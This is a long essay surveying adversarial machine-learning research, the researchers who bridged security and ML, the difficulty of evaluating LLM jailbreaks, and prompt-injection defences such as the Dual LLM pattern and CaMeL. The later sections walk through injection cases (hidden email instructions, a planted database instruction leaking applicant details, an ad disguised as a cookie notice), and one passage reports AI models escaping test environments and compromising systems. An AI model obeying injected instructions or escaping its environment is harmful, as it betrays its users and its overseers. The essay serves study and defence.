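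The contest is better evidence that a scoring rule can change how people attack. The winners said they first considered building copies of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had used. Criminals don't compete on a leaderboard, so they would choose whichever method took less money and effort overall.

In a malware contest the year before, the winning attackers hid each malicious program inside another program. All 50 of their samples got past every detector, including the winning defence, which had stopped 77% of the malware competitors submitted.

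### Four positions

Apruzzese's team drew four recommendations from this material:

1. A threat model should state what the attacker knows and can do for every part of a system, not just the model.
2. It should include the costs to both attacker and defender.
3. Companies and academics should work together, for example through rewards for reporting flaws or published outlines of real systems.
4. Researchers should release their code, and colleagues should treat mistakes in it as something to learn from.

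The second most directly affects which attacks are worth studying. A designer first judges how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with the resources the attack would take, including time. The likelihood and the possible damage together give the risk. The designer then builds a defence only if the risk justifies the cost of building it.

The person who bears the damage from an attack may not be the one who could prevent it. If ransomware gets past a detector and the victim pays the ransom, the company that sold the detector may lose almost nothing, because its contract or insurance protects it. The company could then be better off doing nothing, even when the total damage is large.

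A reviewer of the paper warned against confusing defences that hold up when the attacker can only send queries with defences that work only because the attacker doesn't know about them. The reviewer thought it unreasonable to assume such ignorance. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted the distinction, but thought it unfair to reject a paper just because its attacker has limited knowledge.

Apruzzese's team expected supporters of Kerckhoffs' principle to resist this point, and counted Carlini's 2019 team and Arp's team among them. Arp's team had listed ten pitfalls in using machine learning as a security tool. Apruzzese's team based its review method partly on theirs, but applied it to the security of machine learning itself.

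### How much access outsiders have

In their next survey, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked about practitioners' systems rather than their opinions. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), they asked 271 practitioners whether outsiders had the access needed for each of the six most studied attacks. They collected the answers between April and July 2023 and published the results at USENIX Security.

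| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Practitioners who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Model and inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs, without the model | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference (learning a property of the training data) | Model parameters | 4.8% |

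All six attacks were therefore possible somewhere, but researchers often assumed too powerful an attacker. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 let the attacker change between 10% and 30% of the training data. Nearly a third of practitioners took no training data from public sources, where an outsider could most easily tamper with it. But 48.1% of practitioners adapted a model that someone else had trained, and the supplier could have planted a backdoor in it without touching the practitioners' own data.

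Grosse and colleagues also found that researchers favoured numbers of queries that few systems allow. Eight of 22 black-box evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of practitioners set their limit in that range. This overstates the mismatch, because such an attack also works on any system with a higher limit. Adding up the survey's categories gives the share of systems that an attack could reach:

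| Queries the attack needs | Practitioners whose systems allow them |
|---|---|
| A few, well under 100 | up to 44% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 24% |
| More than 100,000 | at most 17% |

Reducing an attack from 100,000 queries to 1,000 makes few more systems vulnerable, but reducing it to well below 100 could add many. About 16% of practitioners set no query limit.

The survey team recruited participants through personal contacts, LinkedIn, Twitter and online groups, and most participants worked in Europe or North America. The team's estimated margin of error of about 6% assumes random sampling, which the team did not use. Participants reported only the access they knew about, and a stolen password or a leaked model would give an attacker more. The percentages measure opportunities for attack, not how often anyone used them.

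### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris put the comparison of costs into a formula in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They posted a version in 2023 and published the paper in 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy A, that a share p of its inputs are attacks, and that making it robust lowers its accuracy by z. If every attack fools the ordinary model, its error rate is

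(1 − p)(1 − A) + p.

If attacks have no effect on the robust model, its error rate is 1 − A + z. When all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good if

z = A · p.

Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks, and a standard model classifies 95% of the other inputs correctly but none of the attacks. Its overall accuracy is 94.05%, so a robust model is worth having only if its overall accuracy is higher than that. The cost of training the robust model raises the threshold further.

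Real robust models fall well short of this ideal. In Bunzel's 2026 figures for CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier was 99.5% accurate, while the most robust one was 93.6% accurate on normal images and 75.28% under attack. If attacks always fool the ordinary classifier, the robust one makes fewer errors only when more than about 7.3% of inputs are attacks. Goodfellow's 2018 comparison gave almost the same figure, 7.1%.

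If an attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about one input in 1,300. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. Their advice that most companies don't need robust models therefore depends on estimates of attack rates and harm that few companies can check.

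They rated how realistic the main kinds of attack were for an average company, relying partly on their own judgement. They considered poisoning unrealistic, white-box attacks impractical, and evasion with limited access realistic. They classed the theft of training data and models as solvable, largely through differential privacy. That seems optimistic, since strong privacy still makes image classifiers much less accurate. Their view of poisoning is also open to doubt, because an earlier survey by Grosse had recorded cases in practice.

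Raff's team then examined eight supposedly real cases, mostly from a public list kept by the US non-profit MITRE. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese tax office, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. The team proposed adding fingerprint checks, in-person registration or cryptographic keys, none of which requires a more robust model.

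The strongest case for robustness involved Cylance, an antivirus product that anyone could buy and take apart. Its list of trusted files revealed which strings made a program seem harmless, and malware with those strings added got past the detector. This was a white-box attack, the kind the team had rated impractical for most companies. As with ad-blockers, the attacker could study a copy of the product. The eight cases were chosen partly because they were well known, so they cannot show how often attackers have this kind of access.

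The team thought governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' products should plan for robustness now. Others should plan for it eventually, since attackers would turn to harder methods once companies had blocked the easy ones.

### The case for studying rare attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce an online exchange from July 2022 in which Battista Biggio defended the research to two employees of the antivirus company Sophos. Konstantin Berlin, the head of its AI team, asked why he should prioritize adversarial examples when plenty of more common attacks already got through. He bet that Sophos could block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale. Biggio replied that the attacks reveal blind spots and show that models do not learn what people expect. He added that his group had never meant to defeat a complete antivirus product.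 Apruzzese's team thought both had a point, because Berlin had mass attacks in mind while researchers usually study a few subtle ones.

Another reason to study attacks early is that defences take time to develop. A company that waits until an attack is common has to find a defence while it is losing money, and researchers needed several years to learn how to test defences reliably. White-box tests also help defenders prepare, by measuring what an attacker could do after a leak or with better methods than anyone has yet. Such an attacker may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one who makes random changes to a file and keeps the most successful, but otherwise proceeds much as in a gradient attack.

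These arguments justify studying an attack, but not necessarily paying to defend every system against it. To decide whether to pay for a defense, an owner needs to know which attacks the system faces. *FRAME* (2025) offers owners without special expertise a method for ranking attacks that takes the system's context into account. Its rankings agreed closely with those of experts across six applications, but experts may share a mistaken idea of what attackers do.

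Records of real attacks would be a better check, but few exist. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese for the lack of evidence that anyone has used gradients to get past an intrusion detector, and treats that lack as a reason to avoid resource-intensive defences. But companies can report only the attacks they notice, and they may not disclose those. The title of Apruzzese's paper makes a stronger claim than its conclusion. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", and in the paper they called for forensic methods that could settle the question.

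## How researchers moved between the fields

The two fields' shared papers and meetings depended heavily on people who trained in one field and later published in the other. The best documented of these people are also the most successful, so they are a biased sample that leaves out everyone who wrote one paper for the other field and went back. Their careers show how a researcher could move between the fields, but not how many did.

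### From security to machine learning

Nicholas Carlini began in computer security. He studied at Berkeley under David Wagner, who had become known for his work in cryptography. dblp lists their first joint papers in 2012, on counting scanned ballots and on extensions to the Chrome browser. Two years later, before Carlini worked on neural networks, they broke published defences against return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together fragments of code that a program already contains.

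In 2016 Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and six others published a paper at USENIX Security that used hidden voice commands to attack speech recognition. That summer Carlini and Wagner published attacks on defensive distillation. Carlini wrote his 2018 thesis on defences for neural networks. The same year he published his first paper at a major machine learning conference, a study that broke defences accepted at ICLR. Wagner has remained at Berkeley, and in 2025 the two worked together on a defence against prompt injection.

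Patrick McDaniel, who worked on network security, supervised Nicolas Papernot at Pennsylvania State University. Their 2015 paper presenting a threat model for attacks on deep networks was among Papernot's first on the subject. According to the Vector Institute's *Nicolas Papernot*, he then spent a year at Google Brain and has helped choose papers for both the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

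Papernot is now an associate professor at the University of Toronto, with appointments in engineering, computer science and law. CleverHans, his research group's website, lists him as co-director of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes his plan to use cryptography, one of security's oldest tools, to check whether countries are keeping to AI treaties.

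Florian Tramèr moved from security into machine learning earlier in his career. MLconf's *Florian Tramèr*, written shortly before he started his doctorate, lists his main interests as cryptography and security, but he was already studying machine learning services and had helped build a tool that looks for unfair decisions by algorithms. His 2016 paper on stealing models won a Test of Time Award at USENIX Security in August 2026, according to University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award*. Tramèr earned his doctorate at Stanford under the cryptographer Dan Boneh, spent a year at Google Brain and now leads a group at ETH Zurich, according to Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*.

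Dawn Song and Martín Abadi were established security researchers before deep learning became popular. Song, a professor at Berkeley, did her doctorate under Doug Tygar, who helped organise the 2012 Dagstuhl workshop. In 2006 she co-wrote a paper on misleading programs that learn to recognise computer worms, and in 2017 she and Carlini showed that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one. Abadi had spent many years on the formal analysis of security protocols. At Google he worked on machine learning software and on the 2016 method for training neural networks with differential privacy.

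### From machine learning and theory to security

Ian Goodfellow earned his doctorate in Montreal in 2014, on deep learning and computer vision, with Yoshua Bengio as one of his two advisers. He was still a student when he joined the group that reported adversarial examples in 2013. Within three years he was writing papers with security researchers, including Papernot's paper on attacking a model through a substitute and Abadi's on private training. He later worked at OpenAI, Apple and Google DeepMind.

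Aleksander Mądry trained at MIT in algorithms and optimisation, and in 2017 he framed robustness as a min-max optimisation problem. He joined OpenAI in 2023, where he first led a team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Zico Kolter, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on provable defences, including randomised smoothing. He published a paper on certified robustness with Carlini and Tramèr at ICLR in 2023. In 2024 he joined OpenAI's board and took charge of its safety and security committee.

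Battista Biggio came from Fabio Roli's pattern recognition group in Cagliari, which was already working on spam filters. He attacked training data and PDF detectors before most deep learning researchers had heard of such attacks. He and Carlini were among the editors of the AISec proceedings in 2019, and in 2022 they published a NeurIPS paper on how to tell when an attack has failed for technical reasons. Biggio was still a professor in Cagliari in October 2026.

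Researchers from the two fields changed their work in different ways. Carlini and Papernot, who came from security, took up a new subject and later published in both fields. On the machine learning side, Goodfellow, Mądry and Kolter took up new questions and worked with some new colleagues, but they published most of their work on robustness at machine learning conferences.

### The nine authors of the 2019 guidelines

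Researchers with several kinds of training wrote the guidelines for testing defences. Three of them (Athalye, Rauber and Tsipras) were still doctoral students.

| Author | Field of training or early research | Employer or university in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini | Computer security | Google |
| Nicolas Papernot | Computer security | Google |
| Anish Athalye | Computer systems and security | MIT |
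| Ian Goodfellow | Deep learning | Google |
| Alexey Kurakin | Machine learning | Google |
| Jonas Rauber | Machine learning | University of Tübingen |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Machine learning | MIT |
| Wieland Brendel | Computational neuroscience | University of Tübingen |
| Aleksander Mądry | Algorithms and optimisation | MIT |

Only three of the nine researchers who wrote the guidelines had a background in security, although the main requirement, testing against adaptive attacks, comes from that field. Machine learning researchers therefore helped write the rules their own papers would have to meet. Several of the nine had seen why such rules were needed, because Carlini had attacked defences by Papernot, Goodfellow, Mądry and Tsipras, and only the one by Mądry and Tsipras had held up.

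### One author's papers by venue

Carlini's publications show how one researcher moved between the fields. The table combines dblp's record of them, which runs to August 2025, with the machine learning papers that ML Anthology's *Carlini, Nicholas* page lists for all of 2025. It leaves out preprints, talks and notes on workshop sessions. The last column covers other conferences, such as CRYPTO and SaTML, and the workshops that dblp lists.

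| Year | Four main security conferences | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2017 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2020 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2021 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 2024 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2025 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 40 | 14 |

He kept working in security. Thirteen of his 18 papers at the main security conferences appeared after his first ICML paper, and he published them at about twice his earlier yearly rate. From 2018 he published three papers at machine learning conferences for each one at a security conference. The 2025 count of security papers may be too low because dblp's record ends in August.

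Carlini's home page lists three best paper awards from security conferences and three from ICML, a machine learning conference. He still had to adjust to each audience. At CRYPTO in 2020 he explained to cryptographers what a fully connected neural network is, and on his page he advises machine learning researchers to skip that part of the recording.

Counts of joint papers can mislead because one researcher can account for many of them. Tramèr co-wrote 33 of the 72 papers in the table.

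### Supervisors, laboratories and broken defences

Supervision explains many of the moves from security. Wagner and McDaniel let their students write theses about neural networks while staying in security groups, so the students learned to think about attackers from people who had done so for years. Those students' own students can now start in work that combines both fields, without moving from one to the other. Javier Rando's page, for example, describes him as a doctoral student of Tramèr and Mrinmaya Sachan at ETH Zurich, working on AI safety and language models.

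Carlini, Papernot and Tramèr all spent time at Google Brain after their doctorates, and Goodfellow was there when Carlini and Papernot arrived. In 2019 Goodfellow, Carlini, Papernot and three colleagues published *MixMatch* at NeurIPS, a method for training classifiers when most of the data has no labels. The method has nothing to do with attackers. Two of those colleagues also worked on security research. David Berthelot, the first author of *MixMatch*, joined Carlini and Papernot on a paper about copying neural networks at USENIX Security in 2020. Colin Raffel worked with Carlini on extracting training data from GPT-2, published at the same conference a year later.

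Google Brain, an industrial laboratory, was interested in both security and machine learning, and it made joint papers easy because researchers from the two fields shared an employer, computers and colleagues. But it may have hired people who already wanted to work across fields and might have written joint papers elsewhere, so the papers alone cannot show how much the laboratory contributed.

Researchers from the two fields also came together through shared software. XPRIZE's *Nicolas Papernot*, which dates from his student days, lists him as a co-author of CleverHans, a library of standard attacks. Goodfellow, Kurakin and Carlini also contributed to it, while Rauber and Brendel wrote a similar package, Foolbox. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2019 guidelines had thus worked on tools for attacking models. People who maintain such tools have to agree on details that a paper can leave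 vague, such as whether a limit of 8 means eight steps of a pixel value or eight per cent of its range.

Some collaborations began with an attack. Carlini broke Papernot's defence in 2016, and from 2019 to 2023 the two published seven conference papers together, two in security and five in machine learning. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked a defence whose lead inventor was Guneet Dhillon. Dhillon and Carlini later found an error in the attackers' version of the defence. The original attack did not work on the correct version, but a new one did, and Dhillon and Carlini published an erratum in 2020.

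Mądry's case is different because his CIFAR-10 defence withstood attack. In 2020 he and Brendel joined Tramèr and Carlini to break thirteen other defences. Breaking someone's defence could just as easily have made an enemy, and researchers who stopped talking after a dispute would not have written a joint paper.

Evidence about larger groups is thinner, and Paracha and Arshad did not sort co-authors by field in their bibliometric study. A study of movement between the fields would have to identify everyone who published on robustness at the main conferences, establish their training and employers, and follow both those who moved and those who didn't. Studying only prominent researchers makes moving look like a cause of success, when researchers who were already well known may have found it easier to get a hearing in another field.

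### From universities and research laboratories to AI companies

In March 2025 Carlini left Google DeepMind, which had absorbed Google Brain, for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that getting permission to publish had become much harder, and that he had managed to write his papers only by pushing ahead regardless of the rules. He thought that research on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that papers should not read like press releases or legal briefs.

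This is one side of a dispute, and he kept the details of his complaints private. His publication list can't resolve the dispute, because the drop from 14 papers in 2023 to eight in 2024 could have many causes, and he warned that outsiders might see nothing wrong with his output.

Several potential funders were interested in a new security nonprofit, and he briefly considered applying for a university post. He chose a company instead, mainly because someone inside can influence the design of a large model before its release. He also thought he was better at doing technical work than supervising it, and he could leave a job after two months without wasting donors' money.

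As Carlini understood it, Anthropic publishes its safety research because every developer needs it, but keeps its methods for training models and designing products secret. It may be hard to separate the two when a flaw comes from the way a company trained its model. Carlini talked to staff, from the founders to junior researchers, for more than twenty hours before he accepted the job. He admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances, and he wrote that nobody should trust a company completely. His independence therefore depends on Anthropic's assurances and on how easily he could find another job, and a researcher just out of a doctorate has fewer assurances and fewer other jobs to choose from.

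Carlini planned to stay at Anthropic for a year and was still there in 2026. Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (April 2026) covers his demonstration that Claude Opus 4.6 could find and exploit weaknesses in popular open-source programs. He had returned to software security, the subject of his early papers, but now used a language model to search for weaknesses. His job may also have widened beyond research. Willison's *12 posts tagged "nicholas-carlini"* relays a report that Carlini and two Anthropic managers were to meet the US Commerce Department during a dispute over export controls on the company's models. If he speaks for Anthropic to the government, he will find it harder to appear independent of the company.

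Rando also moved to Anthropic. *Position*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that the field has made no progress on language models. It lists Rando and Carlini at Anthropic, and Tramèr and Jie Zhang at ETH Zurich. The four complain that companies change closed models without notice, so outsiders can't check earlier results. Anthropic's own models are closed, so Rando and Carlini were evidently able to sign a criticism that applies to their employer. But the criticism is of general practice, so it is only weak evidence that they could publish a serious flaw in one of Anthropic's models if the company objected.

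Such joint work also helps universities keep up with the companies. Papernot and Tramèr have both stayed in academic posts, and dblp's *Nicolas Papernot* page lists a 2026 paper they wrote with others on securing AI agents that operate a computer. But researchers outside the companies depend on what the companies disclose.

In October 2026, after AI models had escaped from test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They included Biggio, Bengio, who had supervised Goodfellow, and Boneh, who had supervised Tramèr. The signatories wanted companies to report every such failure to an international body, which would eventually make the reports public. They still regarded "the AI and security communities" as separate and called for them to collaborate.

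## Language models and the two fields' standards, 2023 to 2026

By the early 2020s, researchers in both fields largely agreed on how to test an image classifier's robustness. They fixed a limit on how far the attacker could change each pixel, then attacked the model with full knowledge of its defence. Many of them then turned to language models, which write text of any length in response to almost any request, and neither part of the test was easy to apply to them. Work on images continued, and Waseda University's list for August 2026 includes both clothing patterns that hide people from cameras and attacks on the documents a chatbot looks up.

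### Judging a harmful answer

Suppose a researcher changes each pixel value in a photograph of a cat by at most eight steps out of 255, and a classifier labels it "dog". Anybody can check the size of the change and the wrong label. Now suppose the researcher uses a jailbreak to get round a chatbot's rules and asks how to build a bomb. The attack succeeds if the chatbot's answer is harmful, but Rando and colleagues point out in *Position* that nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". Even a person reading the answer may not know whether the instructions would work.

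To decide whether an attack had succeeded, early studies searched the model's answer for set phrases, and later ones used another language model as a judge. Such judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, and an attacker may be able to fool them too. They can also make a defence that resembles them look better than it is. If 100 attacks produce harmful answers and the judge detects 80 of them, a defence that filters answers with the same model will block those 80. The measured success rate will then be zero, although 20 harmful answers got through.

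Researchers have also dropped the limit on how much an attacker may change the input. They needed one for images because the right label depends on the picture, and an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog hasn't fooled a classifier that answers "dog". A chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt, so the attacker may use almost any prompt. There are trivial exceptions, such as supplying a harmful text and asking the model to repeat it. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier, since anybody can train one to give wrong labels.

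Without a limit on the attacker's inputs, the main defences for images cannot be applied as they stand, because adversarial training has to search for the worst permitted input and a certificate has to cover a defined set of inputs. Gradients are also less useful for text, because an attacker has to swap whole words or parts of words. Rando and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that people still found stronger attacks than programs did. AI agents have since invented stronger attack algorithms, but that does not show whether these outperform people.

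Machine unlearning lost its clear definition when researchers applied it to language models. Originally, they wanted to remove one record from a trained model so that nobody could distinguish the result from a model trained without it, and exact methods for this exist. With language models, they try to remove a whole topic, such as biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, but nobody can list the records this covers. Unclear boundaries around the training data had also undermined membership tests.

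### Objections and advice

Rando and colleagues record several opposing views. One is that the problems look harder because researchers are finally studying real problems. Researchers could have invented an artificial limit for language models too, such as allowing only jailbreaks of a fixed length, but they have mostly chosen not to. People who hold this view accept much of what *Position* describes and dispute only whether it is bad.

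Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a chatbot only has to never give certain answers, while an image classifier has to answer "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole but not for pictures of a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into several innocent ones.

Companies can also surround a model with filters and keep the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from testing the system properly.

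The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of average attacks, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. That claim is hard to reconcile with their argument that nobody can measure progress reliably. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion than their title, "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". It shows that the field often cannot tell whether it is making progress.

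They advise researchers to say whether a paper studies a real vulnerability or a scientific question, and want others to judge it accordingly. Showing that a chatbot gives dangerous answers can be worthwhile even if nobody can measure the danger exactly. A scientific paper should study a formal problem small enough to measure. Gilmer and colleagues gave much the same advice about images in 2018.

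### Proposals for simpler tests

At about the same time as the first version of *Position*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached a similar diagnosis and spent more of their paper on remedies. They define the quantity a robustness test should measure as

δ\*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d( f(x), f(x̃) ),

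where C(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may use in place of x, and d measures how much the model's output changes. For a classifier, d is simply 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. For a chatbot, researchers agree on neither C nor d.

Many chatbot tests also fail to separate robustness from what the developer wanted the model to do. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. If a developer never trained its model to avoid this, the model may fail without any attack, so its low score does not measure how well it withstands attacks.

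Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing one narrow kind of harm at a time, preferably one that a simple program can detect, such as the use of slurs. They also propose training a model to reveal a secret key only if the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The researcher then knows that a successful prompt exists and can immediately see whether an attack has found one.

This would help because one check from the 2019 guidelines no longer works. The check was that an attack with no limit should always succeed, but automated attacks on chatbots often fail even with no limit and no added defence. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attack is weak.

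Schwinn and colleagues also want academics to use open models whose versions stay fixed, and to build public leaderboards like those for image classifiers. They acknowledge that simplified tests could miss what real attackers do. For example, people, not an algorithm, discovered that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past most leading models. The hidden key is best seen as a test of search methods, because finding it would not show that a chatbot is safe.

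Some researchers have tried to apply the older standards to language models. Judging by the titles in Waseda's list for August 2026, one paper compares jailbreaks using the same number of queries for each, and another offers certificates for multi-turn conversations.

In 2025, Schwinn and colleagues doubted that outsiders would break defences for language models as often as they had broken those for images, because the experiments cost so much more. But that October, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Researchers still expected defences for language models to be tested against adaptive attacks, although earlier definitions of success no longer applied.

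### Prompt injection and the return of systems security

Success is easier to define for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page often wants a specific result, such as an email to a particular address, and a tester can check whether the email went out.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a database runs commands that an attacker has typed into a web form. In both attacks, a program mixes trusted instructions with untrusted data. Willison thinks training a model to spot attacks will never be enough, because a 99% detection rate is too low for security. If a filter has a 99% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

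In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. In 2025 Google DeepMind turned this idea into a working system called CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning".

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example. A user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

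1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address from it and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags the contents as untrusted.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address. The address gets the same tag, because it came from the email.
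4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. The reminder can go out if the recipient is someone the user trusts. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward all the user's mail to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the instruction, and the quarantined model cannot forward anything. The attacker cannot add a step to the program, so the control flow (which tools run and in what order) stays as planned.

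The attacker can still try to change the data. The hidden text might make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design would then have sent the reminder to that address, and in another task it might have sent a confidential document. CaMeL catches this in the last step, as long as the policy is right and the user doesn't approve the address without checking it.

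The tags, called capabilities, record where a value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to security research of the 1970s and 1980s. Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, welcomed CaMeL on his blog, Schneier on Security, as an apparently important advance (*Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, 2025).

Others also began to restrict what agents can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper in which 11 authors from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft recommend designs that prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. In *Practical AI Agent Security*, Meta says it based its rule for agents partly on a security policy for the Chromium browser.

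These designs try to limit the damage an attacker can do by fooling the language model, which remains as easy to fool as before. Critics of research that studied models in isolation had long asked for this kind of protection. It does not help against jailbreaks, because CaMeL trusts the user's request, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent handles office work, banking, Slack messages and travel. It has 97 ordinary tasks, and attackers hide instructions in the data the agent reads. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) quotes a 67% completion rate for CaMeL from the original research. Later tests by other teams gave a wider range of completion rates.

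| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks, policies off | 67–71% | 5 of 622 |
| Banking tasks, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| All AgentDojo tasks, adapted version | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |

The first two rows come from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), in which Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL with two language models and counted only attack runs that finished. Policies made the agent fail nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise do, because many banking tasks involve acting on untrusted data. The third row comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system that completed 59 of the 97 tasks, while CaMeL completed 29. The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison, which may partly explain CaMeL's low score.

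The attack results are also less impressive than they look. Garby and colleagues examined all 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, and only 47 of these really test the policies. In the other 97, the attack needs a tool or a file that the agent's program would never use, so separating the two models is generally enough to stop it.

Two of the five successful attacks were among the supposedly easy combinations. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could run any tool the file named, so the program gave control to whoever had written the file.

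CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported that, on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an undefended agent. Somebody has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. If the system asks for approval too often, users may start approving everything.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to every agent in a team, without any policies, and tested the team on multi-step professional tasks. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two most capable.

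### Gaps in CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of a secret. Garby and colleagues adapt an example that security researchers have known for decades. A program starts with two variables, A and B, both true, and then does the following:

1. If the customer's bank balance is above some threshold, set A to false.
2. If A is still true, set B to false.
3. If B is still true, send an email to an outside address.

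CaMeL would block an email that depended directly on the balance. But when the balance is high, step 2 does not run, so CaMeL never tags B as secret. It lets the email go out, and the recipient can infer that the balance is high. This is a flaw in the tracking more than an easy attack, because an attacker would still have to get such code into the program, which the privileged model writes without seeing untrusted text.

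Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which this cannot happen. They proved that, leaving aside runs that never finish, changing only a program's secret data does not change the probability of any public result. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Their labels for tracking data have roots in earlier work by Martín Abadi, who later helped make private training practical for neural networks.

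With its protections on, their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2. It runs each program in a simulated environment before running it in the real one. It can also declare that it will trust a particular piece of outside data, and a reviewer can see this declaration in the code. Across three language models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill. Tracking where data came from cannot detect this replacement, because the real and false bills would come from the same file.

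Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL into CaMeLoT, which checks the whole program before it runs. If a company's security agent may disconnect a computer only with approval, CaMeL checks for that approval when the agent tries to disconnect it, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. CaMeLoT examines every path through the program in advance and shows the privileged model any path that breaks the rule, so that the model can write a better program. Its analysis of loops is conservative, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

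Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the privileged model has to plan every click without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had this model write programs that could handle many possible screens. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of everyday computer tasks.

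An attacker who cannot add a step to an agent's program can still influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues, including Papernot and Tramèr, disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The program already contained an instruction to dismiss such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies are of little use here, because a click at a given position can do anything from closing a window to deleting a file.

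Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap where several agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a messaging agent. CaMeL protected all three agents, but the database contained a planted instruction. The messaging agent received the summary as part of its orders, so it trusted the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

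Their solution is to send orders and data between agents separately, with the tags attached. In tests on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the new method.

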